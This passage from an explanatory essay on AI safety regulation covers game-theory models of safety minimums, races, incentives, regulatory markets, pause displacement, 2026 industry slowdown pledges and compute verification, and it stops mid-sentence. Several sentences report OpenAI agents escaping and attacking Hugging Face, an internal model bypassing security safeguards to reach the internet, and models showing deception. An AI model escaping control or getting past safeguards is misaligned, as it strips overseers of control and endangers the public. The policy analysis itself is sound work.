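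If the companies in the worked example bargain this way, a minimum of 1.8 still lowers safety to 1.8. The general developer contributes 0.9 and takes about 89% of the revenue, and the specialist breaks even. But only minimums between roughly 1.75 and 2 now backfire, instead of those between 1.5 and 2.

When the revenue shares are fixed, the rule is most dangerous if the general developer earns most of the money, because that company then does most of the safety work without a rule and has the most to cut. In the worked example, minimums between 1.8 and 2 backfire if the general developer gets 20% of the revenue. If it gets 80%, minimums between about 1.22 and 2 backfire, and a badly chosen one could remove more than a third of the product's safety.

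In the PNAS version, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They simulated 49,686 games with different legal minimums and revenue splits, and tried three ways of bargaining: maximising the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller of the two. Some rules backfired under all three, but only in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Rules that left both companies better off covered a wider range.

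They also proved that in any game of this type where both companies would invest in performance and safety without a rule, some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire. If nobody would do any safety work without the rule, there is no voluntary work for it to reduce. This kind of backfiring therefore requires an industry that already does some safety work voluntarily, which fits frontier AI better than it fits an industry of reckless developers.

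### How far the model applies to AI law

The specialist in this model either meets the legal minimum or leaves the market, and nobody cheats, hides a product or wants to hurt anyone. The model shows how lawful companies might shift safety work onto each other, but it provides no evidence that criminals would behave worse. Someone who downloads an open-weight AI model to help with a cyberattack will ignore a legal minimum for specialists and does not bargain with a general developer.

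The model also treats safety as a single number and assumes the specialist can make up for anything the general developer leaves undone, but some faults are hard for a specialist to fix. A hospital software company can stop its application from giving advice outside medicine, but it may be unable to find a hidden flaw in a model that someone else trained. If the specialist can't meet the minimum safety standard without help, the general developer can't leave all the work to it. The model also includes only one general developer. Laufer and colleagues note that competition could reduce the problem, because specialists would prefer suppliers that had already invested in safety.

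The main frontier laws avoid the most dangerous arrangement. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's duties on general-purpose models all apply to general developers, and in Laufer's model a minimum that applies only to them never backfires. The EU's postponed rules for high-risk uses will place more duties on companies that build products for those uses. European law will then cover both kinds of company, which is usually the better arrangement in the model, though it can still fail if the general developer's minimum is too low. The comparison with the model is loose because the frontier laws mostly require disclosure, not a minimum level of safety.

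Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that there are few real cases to check the model against, and draw parallels with other industries. One parallel is Amazon's use of outside companies to make deliveries. Investigations documented fatal crashes involving these contractors and strict Amazon policies that put them under pressure. Amazon denied liability, saying the contractor was responsible. Some labour regulators want the law to treat both companies as employers, which resembles setting a safety minimum for both the general developer and the specialist. The parallel makes the mechanism more believable, but nobody has shown that the rules for contractors backfired by making deliveries more dangerous than they would have been without any rules.

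### Racing to finish first

Laufer's two companies cooperate on one product. Competitors have a different reason to neglect safety: it slows them down. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins the race. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team's enmity is how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

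If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.3, the second team could overtake it by doing no safety work. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The second team could still overtake it, but would have to take so much risk that it would be no better off than if it let the leader win.

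More competitors make the race more dangerous because they tend to reduce the leader's advantage. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to cut safety, while a team that is unsure may cut less. This is a reason for caution about laws that make companies publish their progress. It is a weaker objection to requiring incident reports, which reveal less about who is ahead.

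The original model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. In the race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, a law could require both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.5. The second team could then no longer drop to 0, so the leader could raise its own level to 0.8 and still win. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 20%.

If the law binds only the leader, the leader has to choose a safety level of at least 0.5, and the second team can now win with 0.2. The chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though the second team is more careful than it would have been without the law, when it would have chosen 0. The danger rises only through displacement, because a less careful team now wins. Two governments deciding whether to keep to a moratorium face a similar problem.

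These figures depend on the assumption that every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. Some safety work, such as a month of testing before release, does slow a company down. But other safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, as in Laufer's model, so a company would have less reason to drop it in a race.

### Punishing and rewarding developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when developers in a race can punish or reward each other. It uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people tend to copy what has worked for others instead of calculating their best move.

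Pairs of developers compete for a large prize in a race of many rounds. A safe developer loses some payoff in every round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer avoids this loss and moves faster, at a speed of s, but if it wins, a disaster wipes out everything it has gained with probability p.

Suppose s is 1.5. Two unsafe developers finish their race 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Per unit of time, they do better than the safe pair if 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or p is below about 33%. But an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, which tempts others to copy it. Safe development therefore spreads by itself only if p is above 1 − 1/(3 × s), or about 78%. When p is between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they become unsafe by copying each other.

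Starting safe and then copying the rival's last move does not help here, although it often encourages cooperation in repeated games. By the time a safe developer can respond, an unsafe rival may already have an unbeatable lead.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals, which also slows the safe developers somewhat. For example, a company might report a competitor's misconduct to the authorities or refuse to work with it. In the middle range of risk, this kind of punishment reduces unsafe development, even when it is quite inefficient. At low risk, punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little pushes developers into slow, safe work even though they would have gained more, on average, from going fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

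Over-regulation is a real drawback in the model, but it does not reduce safety, because punishment makes no developer more dangerous. The model could not produce such a perverse incentive, since its unsafe developers do no safety work that a rule could lead them to abandon. For the same reason, it cannot be used to test whether a flat fine would discourage violators from being careful.

The definition of low risk is also generous, because a disaster in the model wipes out the unsafe developer's winnings but harms no one else. Unsafe development can therefore count as the better choice even with a 30% chance of disaster. If the public instead lost nine dollars for every dollar the developer lost, with the same speeds, unsafe development would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%. For disasters that could kill many people, over-regulation may be possible only within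 a tiny range of risk levels.

A safe developer can also reward another safe developer by helping it move faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge, but this slows the helper down. Developers who accept help without giving any do better than those who give it, so helpers remain rare, though they still make safe development more attractive. In the middle range, rewards generally reduce unsafe development less than punishment does, except when helping slows the helper a lot but speeds up the recipient far more. The advantage of rewards is that they don't cause over-regulation when risk is low.

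Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment is better when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft. This seems reasonable for ordinary products but less convincing where the unknown risk includes a catastrophe, because too little caution could then do far more harm than too much. A government could also avoid the shortage of helpers by funding safety work itself, since it is not in the race.

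### Promises with penalties

Punishing every unsafe developer causes over-regulation only if the risk is low, but a regulator may not know whether it is. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule meant to work without this knowledge. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution slows the violator down. A developer who never agreed faces no penalty.

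At low risk, most developers decline to promise safety and go fast, which is the better outcome by the model's standard. In the middle range, many promise to be safe and keep their word, partly because developers who are willing to promise will go fast if the other developer refuses. Refusing therefore brings no advantage, while agreeing lets both avoid a dangerous race. At high risk, developers are mostly safe with or without an agreement. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this arrangement with having no penalties and with penalising all unsafe conduct, and finds that it greatly reduces unsafe development in the middle range while avoiding over-regulation.

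| Chance of disaster (with s = 1.5) | No incentives | Punish all unsafe developers | Reward safe developers | Punish only broken promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33%, where going fast pays best | Mostly unsafe | Often safe if punishment is cheap and strong | Mostly unsafe | Mostly unsafe |
| 33% to 78%, where safety pays best but does not spread by itself | Mostly unsafe | Safer | Safer, but usually less so than with punishment | Usually safer than with punishment alone |
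| Above 78%, where safety spreads by itself | Mostly safe | Mostly safe | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |

The penalty for breaking a safety promise has to hurt the developer who breaks it much more than it hurts whoever imposes it. Otherwise, some developers will promise to be safe and then race anyway. An outside institution can avoid part of this problem because it isn't in the race.

SB 53 partly resembles this arrangement because it holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. But those developers must have a framework, just as a company that refuses to sign the EU's Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act.

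That is probably for the best. Voluntary promises work in the model because everyone wants to win a prize and avoid losing it in a disaster. A malicious developer could refuse to promise and would face no penalty under this arrangement. Even among companies that mean no harm, if one refuses, the other responds by dropping its own safety work. That threat is tolerable if a disaster would ruin only the company that caused it, but terrible if it could kill millions of people.

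### Paying inspectors for what they catch

All these penalties depend on somebody noticing unsafe conduct. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire licensed private regulators to check that they meet them. The hope is that these regulators will compete to invent better tests.

In their main example, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one never does. Being good costs a regulator 1 unit more per company. A company can see how good its regulator is before deciding how to behave. A company caught being unsafe has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

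The government could pay regulators only for results, with a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. But once companies learn to behave safely under good regulators, those regulators have nobody to catch. They earn nothing from the better tests they paid for, so they let their standards slip, and the companies become unsafe again.

The alternative is what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. The government pays every regulator but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's expected profits are:

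| Payment rule | Regulator | All companies are unsafe | Companies are safe only under a good regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Good | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty | Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant | Good | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant | Poor | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that a regulator does better by regulating poorly under the bounty, but by regulating well under the vigilant incentive, which pays it for preventing violations as well as for finding them. A larger bounty would not solve the problem. Good regulators could then profit while all companies were unsafe, but each would still lose 1 unit once the companies became safe.

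In this example, the bounty leaves companies about as unsafe as they would be with no regulators, so strictly speaking it is futile. It does harm indirectly, by giving the public the false impression that someone is checking. Bova and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis. The incentive becomes worse if poor regulators catch a few violations, because they then earn a steady income from misconduct that good regulators would have prevented.

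The vigilant incentive still requires skilled government inspectors to find out what regulators missed. If every company is already unsafe, a good regulator loses money in this example, because it usually misses something and has to return its payment. A higher payment would establish the market faster but could cause over-regulation where the risk is low. Bova and colleagues accept that higher payments make sense if unsafe AI could do great harm to outsiders.

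They expect a well-designed market to balance safety and speed better than direct government regulation when the risk is uncertain. That depends heavily on the government's ability to discover failures. For example, the outside groups that investigated OpenAI's escaped agents saw only part of the agents' activity, so it would have been hard to judge those groups on what they missed. A law that held evaluators responsible for missing a danger would also have to give them the right to look for it.

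## Does restraint by careful developers hand the lead to reckless ones?

The displacement objection applies to voluntary restraint as well as to laws, because a careful company loses as much time to a careless rival whether it stops by choice or under orders. In Armstrong's race model, a rule that bound only the leader made a disaster more likely. Whether restraint makes a disaster more likely in practice depends on how far ahead the careful developer is, how much the delay improves safety, and how careful the next developer is.

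### The lead, the delay and the next developer

Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead of its closest rival. If it spends six extra months on safety work, it still finishes first and its system is safer, though people wait six months longer for the benefits. If it spends ten extra months, the rival finishes first, and the leader's safety work does little to protect anyone from the rival's system.

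A real developer can only guess how far ahead it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader would certainly finish first if it didn't delay, and that its system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A delay would lower that chance to 6% but give a rival some probability, p, of finishing first with a system that had an 18% chance. The total risk with the delay would be 6% × (1 − p) + 18% × p, which is below 10% as long as p is less than one third.

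| Leader's risk after the delay (10% without it) | Next developer's risk | The delay lowers total risk if the chance of being overtaken is |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | Anything below 100% |
| 6% | 18% | Below 33% |
| 6% | 40% | Below 12% |
| 9% | 18% | Below 11% |

A delay cannot raise the risk if the next developer is no more dangerous than the leader would have been without the delay, but it easily can if the leader wastes the time, as in the last row. The other two quantities matter just as much as the lead, though people who invoke displacement often discuss only the lead.

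The calculation counts only catastrophes. Someone who expects a rival government to use AI to dominate other countries will also count that government's victory as a loss, even if its system works perfectly.

### A game between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 game theory paper by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, includes this fear of losing in its model. Two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each chooses to race or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both states. A pausing state that wins faces no such risk, but pausing makes winning less likely. Because a pausing state can still win, a "pause" in this model is closer to slow, very careful development than to a halt.

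The states' choices depend on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far ahead the leading state is.
- The winner's advantage is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. At 1, the winner takes everything, and at 0, losing safely is as good as winning.
- The cost of lost control is how bad a catastrophe would be, measured against the value of a safe win. At 2, it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
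- Technological uncertainty is how easily luck can outweigh the leader's advantage.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty)), where the gap is its lead in capability. With an uncertainty of 0.1, equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning, and a state with a lead of 0.2 has an 88% chance. Racing while the other state pauses helps a state as much as a 0.15 increase in its capability would.

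Roussel and colleagues derive formulas for when each state prefers to pause, and find four possible outcomes. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with an uncertainty of 0.1.

| Outcome | What the states do | Cost of lost control when the states are level | Cost of lost control when the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
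| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Preemption, the states race even if they know it may end in ruin, because they fear losing the race more than ruin. In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but a state that expects the other to race will race too. A treaty can help if each state can check that the other is keeping it. In Safe Harmony, a catastrophe would be so bad that neither state needs much persuading to hold back.

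### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Subversion is the purest case of the displacement argument. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning even if it is careful, while the laggard gambles on being reckless because it would probably lose a careful race.

Suppose the gap is 0.2 and losing control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard would win only 12% of the time if both states paused, but 38% of the time if it raced while the leader paused. For the laggard, that gain is worth the added danger. The leader knows this and pauses anyway, because joining the race would expose it to its own 15% risk.

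The laggard therefore wins about three times as often as it would if both states raced, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6% (15% of 38%). In this example, the leader's restraint makes the world safer despite the displacement. With the same speeds, the leader's pause would raise the total risk only if the laggard's system had more than about a 51% chance of catastrophe.

That result favors the pause by assuming that it completely removes the leader's risk. It also counts only catastrophes, so a leader who dreads a rival winning, even safely, would find the trade much less attractive.

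The two states can leave Subversion in several ways. If the laggard came to believe that losing control was more than 3.6 times as bad as winning was good, it would pause too. It would also pause if the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the leader credibly promised to share the benefits. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has the same effect, because it reduces what the laggard expects to gain from sprinting. With an uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.1, both states in the example would pause.

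With a longer lead to overcome, the laggard still races but is less likely to win. If the gap were 0.4, it would win only about 8% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 1%. If the laggard narrowed the gap to 0.1, both states would race and the chance of catastrophe would return to 15%. In this model, measures that preserve the lead, such as export controls on chips, therefore make it safer for the leader to be careful.

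Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but not that the American or Chinese government would give up an advantage because of it. Their 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. Their game also ends when one state wins, although in reality the loser might still build its own system.

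Two of the seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, whose members also commented on drafts. The institute's campaigning is a good reason to examine the assumptions, especially that pausing removes all risk, but the conclusions follow from those assumptions.

### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

A game-theory model that ends with one winner does not cover what happens after a temporary pause. Some critics worry about compute overhang, which is computing power that builds up during a pause and that developers can use all at once afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo raised this objection before he came to favour a delay.

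Suppose better chips and larger data centres double the compute available for training each year. Over three years without a pause, developers would train models with two, four and eight times as much compute as today's, and could learn from each before building the next. After a three-year ban on larger models, they could go straight to a model with eight times as much compute, and safety researchers would have had no chance to test their methods on the models in between.

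Developers would have reached eight times the starting level of training compute by then even without the pause, so the jump does not make AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. The danger comes from skipping the intermediate steps, which a government can restore by lifting the limit gradually. If it let training compute double once a year after the ban, developers would reach eight times the starting level in the sixth year instead of the third. This works only if the rules last that long. If the pause collapses because somebody cheats, all developers may jump at once.

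A pause might also slow the production of chips, because companies would have less reason to buy them. If available compute grew by 50% a year instead of doubling, it would be about 3.4 times today's level after three years. But this effect could be small, because companies would still want chips to run their existing models for customers.

Overhang also weakens the displacement argument somewhat. A leader that stops training but keeps buying chips can catch up quickly, provided no rival has meanwhile built a system that secures a decisive lead. But the leader would have to rush when the pause ends, which may leave little time for testing.

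### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four American AI developers publicly supported slower development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that morning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed later that day.

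Amodei said he had changed his mind about the pace because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

He also argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models show these problems, so researchers can study them directly. He thinks a delay of a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. This is a reasonable argument, but the size of the benefit is his own estimate, and he runs a company that would gain from being trusted.

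The four endorsements committed the companies to very different things. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever competitors did. But he said that common limits on the pace of development would require coordination across the industry, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. A third step, coordination with China, would depend partly on whether anyone could verify compliance.

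Hassabis endorsed the direction and said that the details needed working through. Musk and Altman set no conditions in their short posts, but they made no specific commitments there. Altman said separately that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Amodei wrote that the democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. This is the condition from the eight-month example, so he accepts the displacement argument but thinks some delay is still possible.

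David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that if they did not, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour.

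*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported that other critics had the opposite worry, that a slowdown could entrench the largest companies just as others were trying to catch up. Both objections can be right, because a limit on everyone near the frontier protects whoever is ahead, while a limit on the leaders alone helps their competitors.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

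If all the leading companies slowed down together, none of them would lose ground to the others. But antitrust lawyers may see an agreement among competitors to delay better products as a cartel. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

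In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this was clearly beneficial. A Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the case where this problem is most acute. It quotes a market-leading developer that expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". A company making that offer needs a way to agree on terms with its competitors.

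Antitrust law therefore pushes companies towards acting alone, which is the form of restraint most vulnerable to displacement. A law that imposes the same delay on every developer avoids much of this difficulty, because companies are then obeying the law rather than making a private agreement. Even a company worried about competitors can accept this argument for regulation, though such a law does not address developers in other countries.

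### China's answer

In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026)). China's foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering (The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026)). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)).

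The reaction is understandable because the essay proposed that American companies slow down only as much as their lead allowed, while the government worked to stop China from narrowing it. In Roussel's model, this increases the gap but gives the laggard no reason to think that losing would be tolerable.

Chinese advisers have not softened their position since. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He wanted regulation to focus on making AI trustworthy instead of holding back progress (Faisal (2026), *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). American politicians make similar statements. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no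 moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in the Global Times.

These statements suggest that China will not join a slowdown soon, but they are weaker evidence that its developers are reckless. The developer next in line could also be a careless company in a democracy, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral as well as DeepSeek. The US and Chinese governments have cooperated a little. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

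### What has slowed since September

According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Because that delay followed OpenAI's own accident, it is poor evidence that companies copy each other's restraint.

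Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, according to the technology writer Michael Parekh in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026).

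Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, he put their lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. One six-week delay would take up less than a quarter of a six-month lead, but four would take up nearly all of it. A leader can therefore delay somewhat without being overtaken by China, though not indefinitely, and it can delay much less before an American competitor overtakes it.

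Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. Customers may be less patient than investors. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the September pledges had unsettled some of the startups that buy from the two companies.

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

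Olle Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, called the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that there might be six more generations of models between the start of full recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. The waits would then total at most 84 days, or 360 to 540 days with the legal version. The longer total is close to the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. Both delays would probably be shorter in practice, because a company could keep using its older models for the same research during the wait.

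Anthropic has weakened its promises about pausing. Its original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more conditional policy, arguing that stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on. Amodei now calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company describes its new delays as experiments, so it could end them without breaking a promise.

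The policy change is direct evidence that fear of displacement can weaken a careful developer's commitments. The later delay shows that some restraint is still possible despite that fear. Amodei hopes restraint will spread through what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, and other companies copy those practices. He says that new recruits drawn to Anthropic by a safety practice told this to the companies they had turned down, and those companies then took more interest in the practice.

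Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic also encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. They disagree mostly about whether Anthropic's precautions are anywhere near sufficient.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

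A country can also lose some of its lead when its businesses adopt a rival's models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that American businesses already widely used Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

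The chairmen attributed this to cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the frontier, and to the lack of an American open-weight model that could compete on price and quality. Although it looks at first like regulated American companies losing business to foreign ones, the chairmen did not blame regulation. They would have had a political reason to do so, because their party's president has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

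The content of the laws also makes regulation an unlikely cause. SB 53 does not ban large developers from releasing open-weight models. The essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the main American safety bills consist largely of disclosure requirements. Fear of lawsuits may discourage some American companies from releasing open models, but a company that makes its money by selling access to a model already has a strong reason not to give it away.

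Price therefore explains most of the adoption so far. This is only mildly reassuring about stricter rules, because it shows that customers will switch to a Chinese model if it is cheap and good enough. A licensing system that made American models much more expensive, or kept them off the market for a year, could lead many more to switch.

However, careful developers can lose customers without losing the lead. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models does not directly fund the next one. The chairmen warn, though, that Chinese developers have started to make money from the dependence they have created. Summarizing a support call also requires far less capable AI than superintelligence.

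The chairmen's findings also suggest that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. They concluded that much of China's progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, for example by training on those models' answers. Anthropic makes a similar argument in a policy paper, where it also points to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power through foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in this explanation.

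If the explanation is even partly right, a follower does not gain a full month for every month the leader waits. Suppose half of a follower's progress comes from copying newly released American models. If the leader withholds its new models for six months, the follower might close the gap by three months instead of six. Delaying only the training of the next model would slow the follower less, because it could keep copying the models already on sale until it caught up with them.

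## Can violators be found and stopped?

Software and data are easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model is harder to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips, large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Most plans for catching violators therefore start by tracking compute. They could probably catch a company or state that trains frontier models, but they would do very little about someone who adapts a model another developer has released.

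### Why enforcement starts with chips

Every AI chip has to be made, shipped and installed, and few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI. A government enforcing a licensing law on its own companies would therefore have fairly few buildings to inspect.

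Other governments can see the largest data centers from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that commercial satellite photographs show data halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment, but not the chips inside. The method works best for sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may look like ordinary buildings.

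Analysts can still learn a lot by combining photographs with other evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the processing power of 81,000 H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of measurement.)

If a state hid the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, they would need about 21 megawatts at Horinger's ratio, so satellites might well miss them. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, the cluster would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. During that time, an employee could talk or an intelligence agency could notice the purchases, so the project might be exposed even if the building looked like a warehouse.

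### What inspectors could check

An inspector can know where the chips are without knowing what they are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which treaties states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| What the treaty would do | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
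|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the treaties that states can already verify are about cooperation. A superintelligence ban would require limits on training, and if states signed one tomorrow, they would start without a reliable way to check each other's computations.

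Harack and colleagues describe how such a check could work without exposing a laboratory's secrets. Trusted hardware in the inspected data centre would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string that works like a fingerprint, for each piece of code and data. The inspected state would later send the actual code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together. Computers there would confirm that the code and data matched the fingerprints and test whether the work had followed the rules, and only the result would leave the building.

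Some leading chips already have features that could produce the fingerprints. Adding features to future chips would take several years, and a rival state would struggle to confirm that nothing else had been added. Separate devices attached to a data centre's network might take only several months of concentrated work to design, build and install, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. With either approach, inspectors would have to visit the site and then monitor it continuously to make sure that no traffic bypassed the trusted hardware.

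The study makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, it assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. This pessimism makes its positive conclusion more credible. But the system has many parts that nobody has tested together at scale, and Harack and colleagues list resistance to extremely sophisticated cyberattacks as an open research problem. They also say that computations will stay largely unverifiable unless governments decide to pay for the work.

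They are much less hopeful about weapons. A drone moves around, and no army wants a foreign inspector to examine its software. Cyberweapons are harder still to monitor, because a state can develop and store them in secret. A treaty might therefore limit the training of the most powerful models but leave governments free to build some of the most harmful applications.

### A treaty written with cheating in mind

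The most detailed proposal for a verified ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition with these rules:

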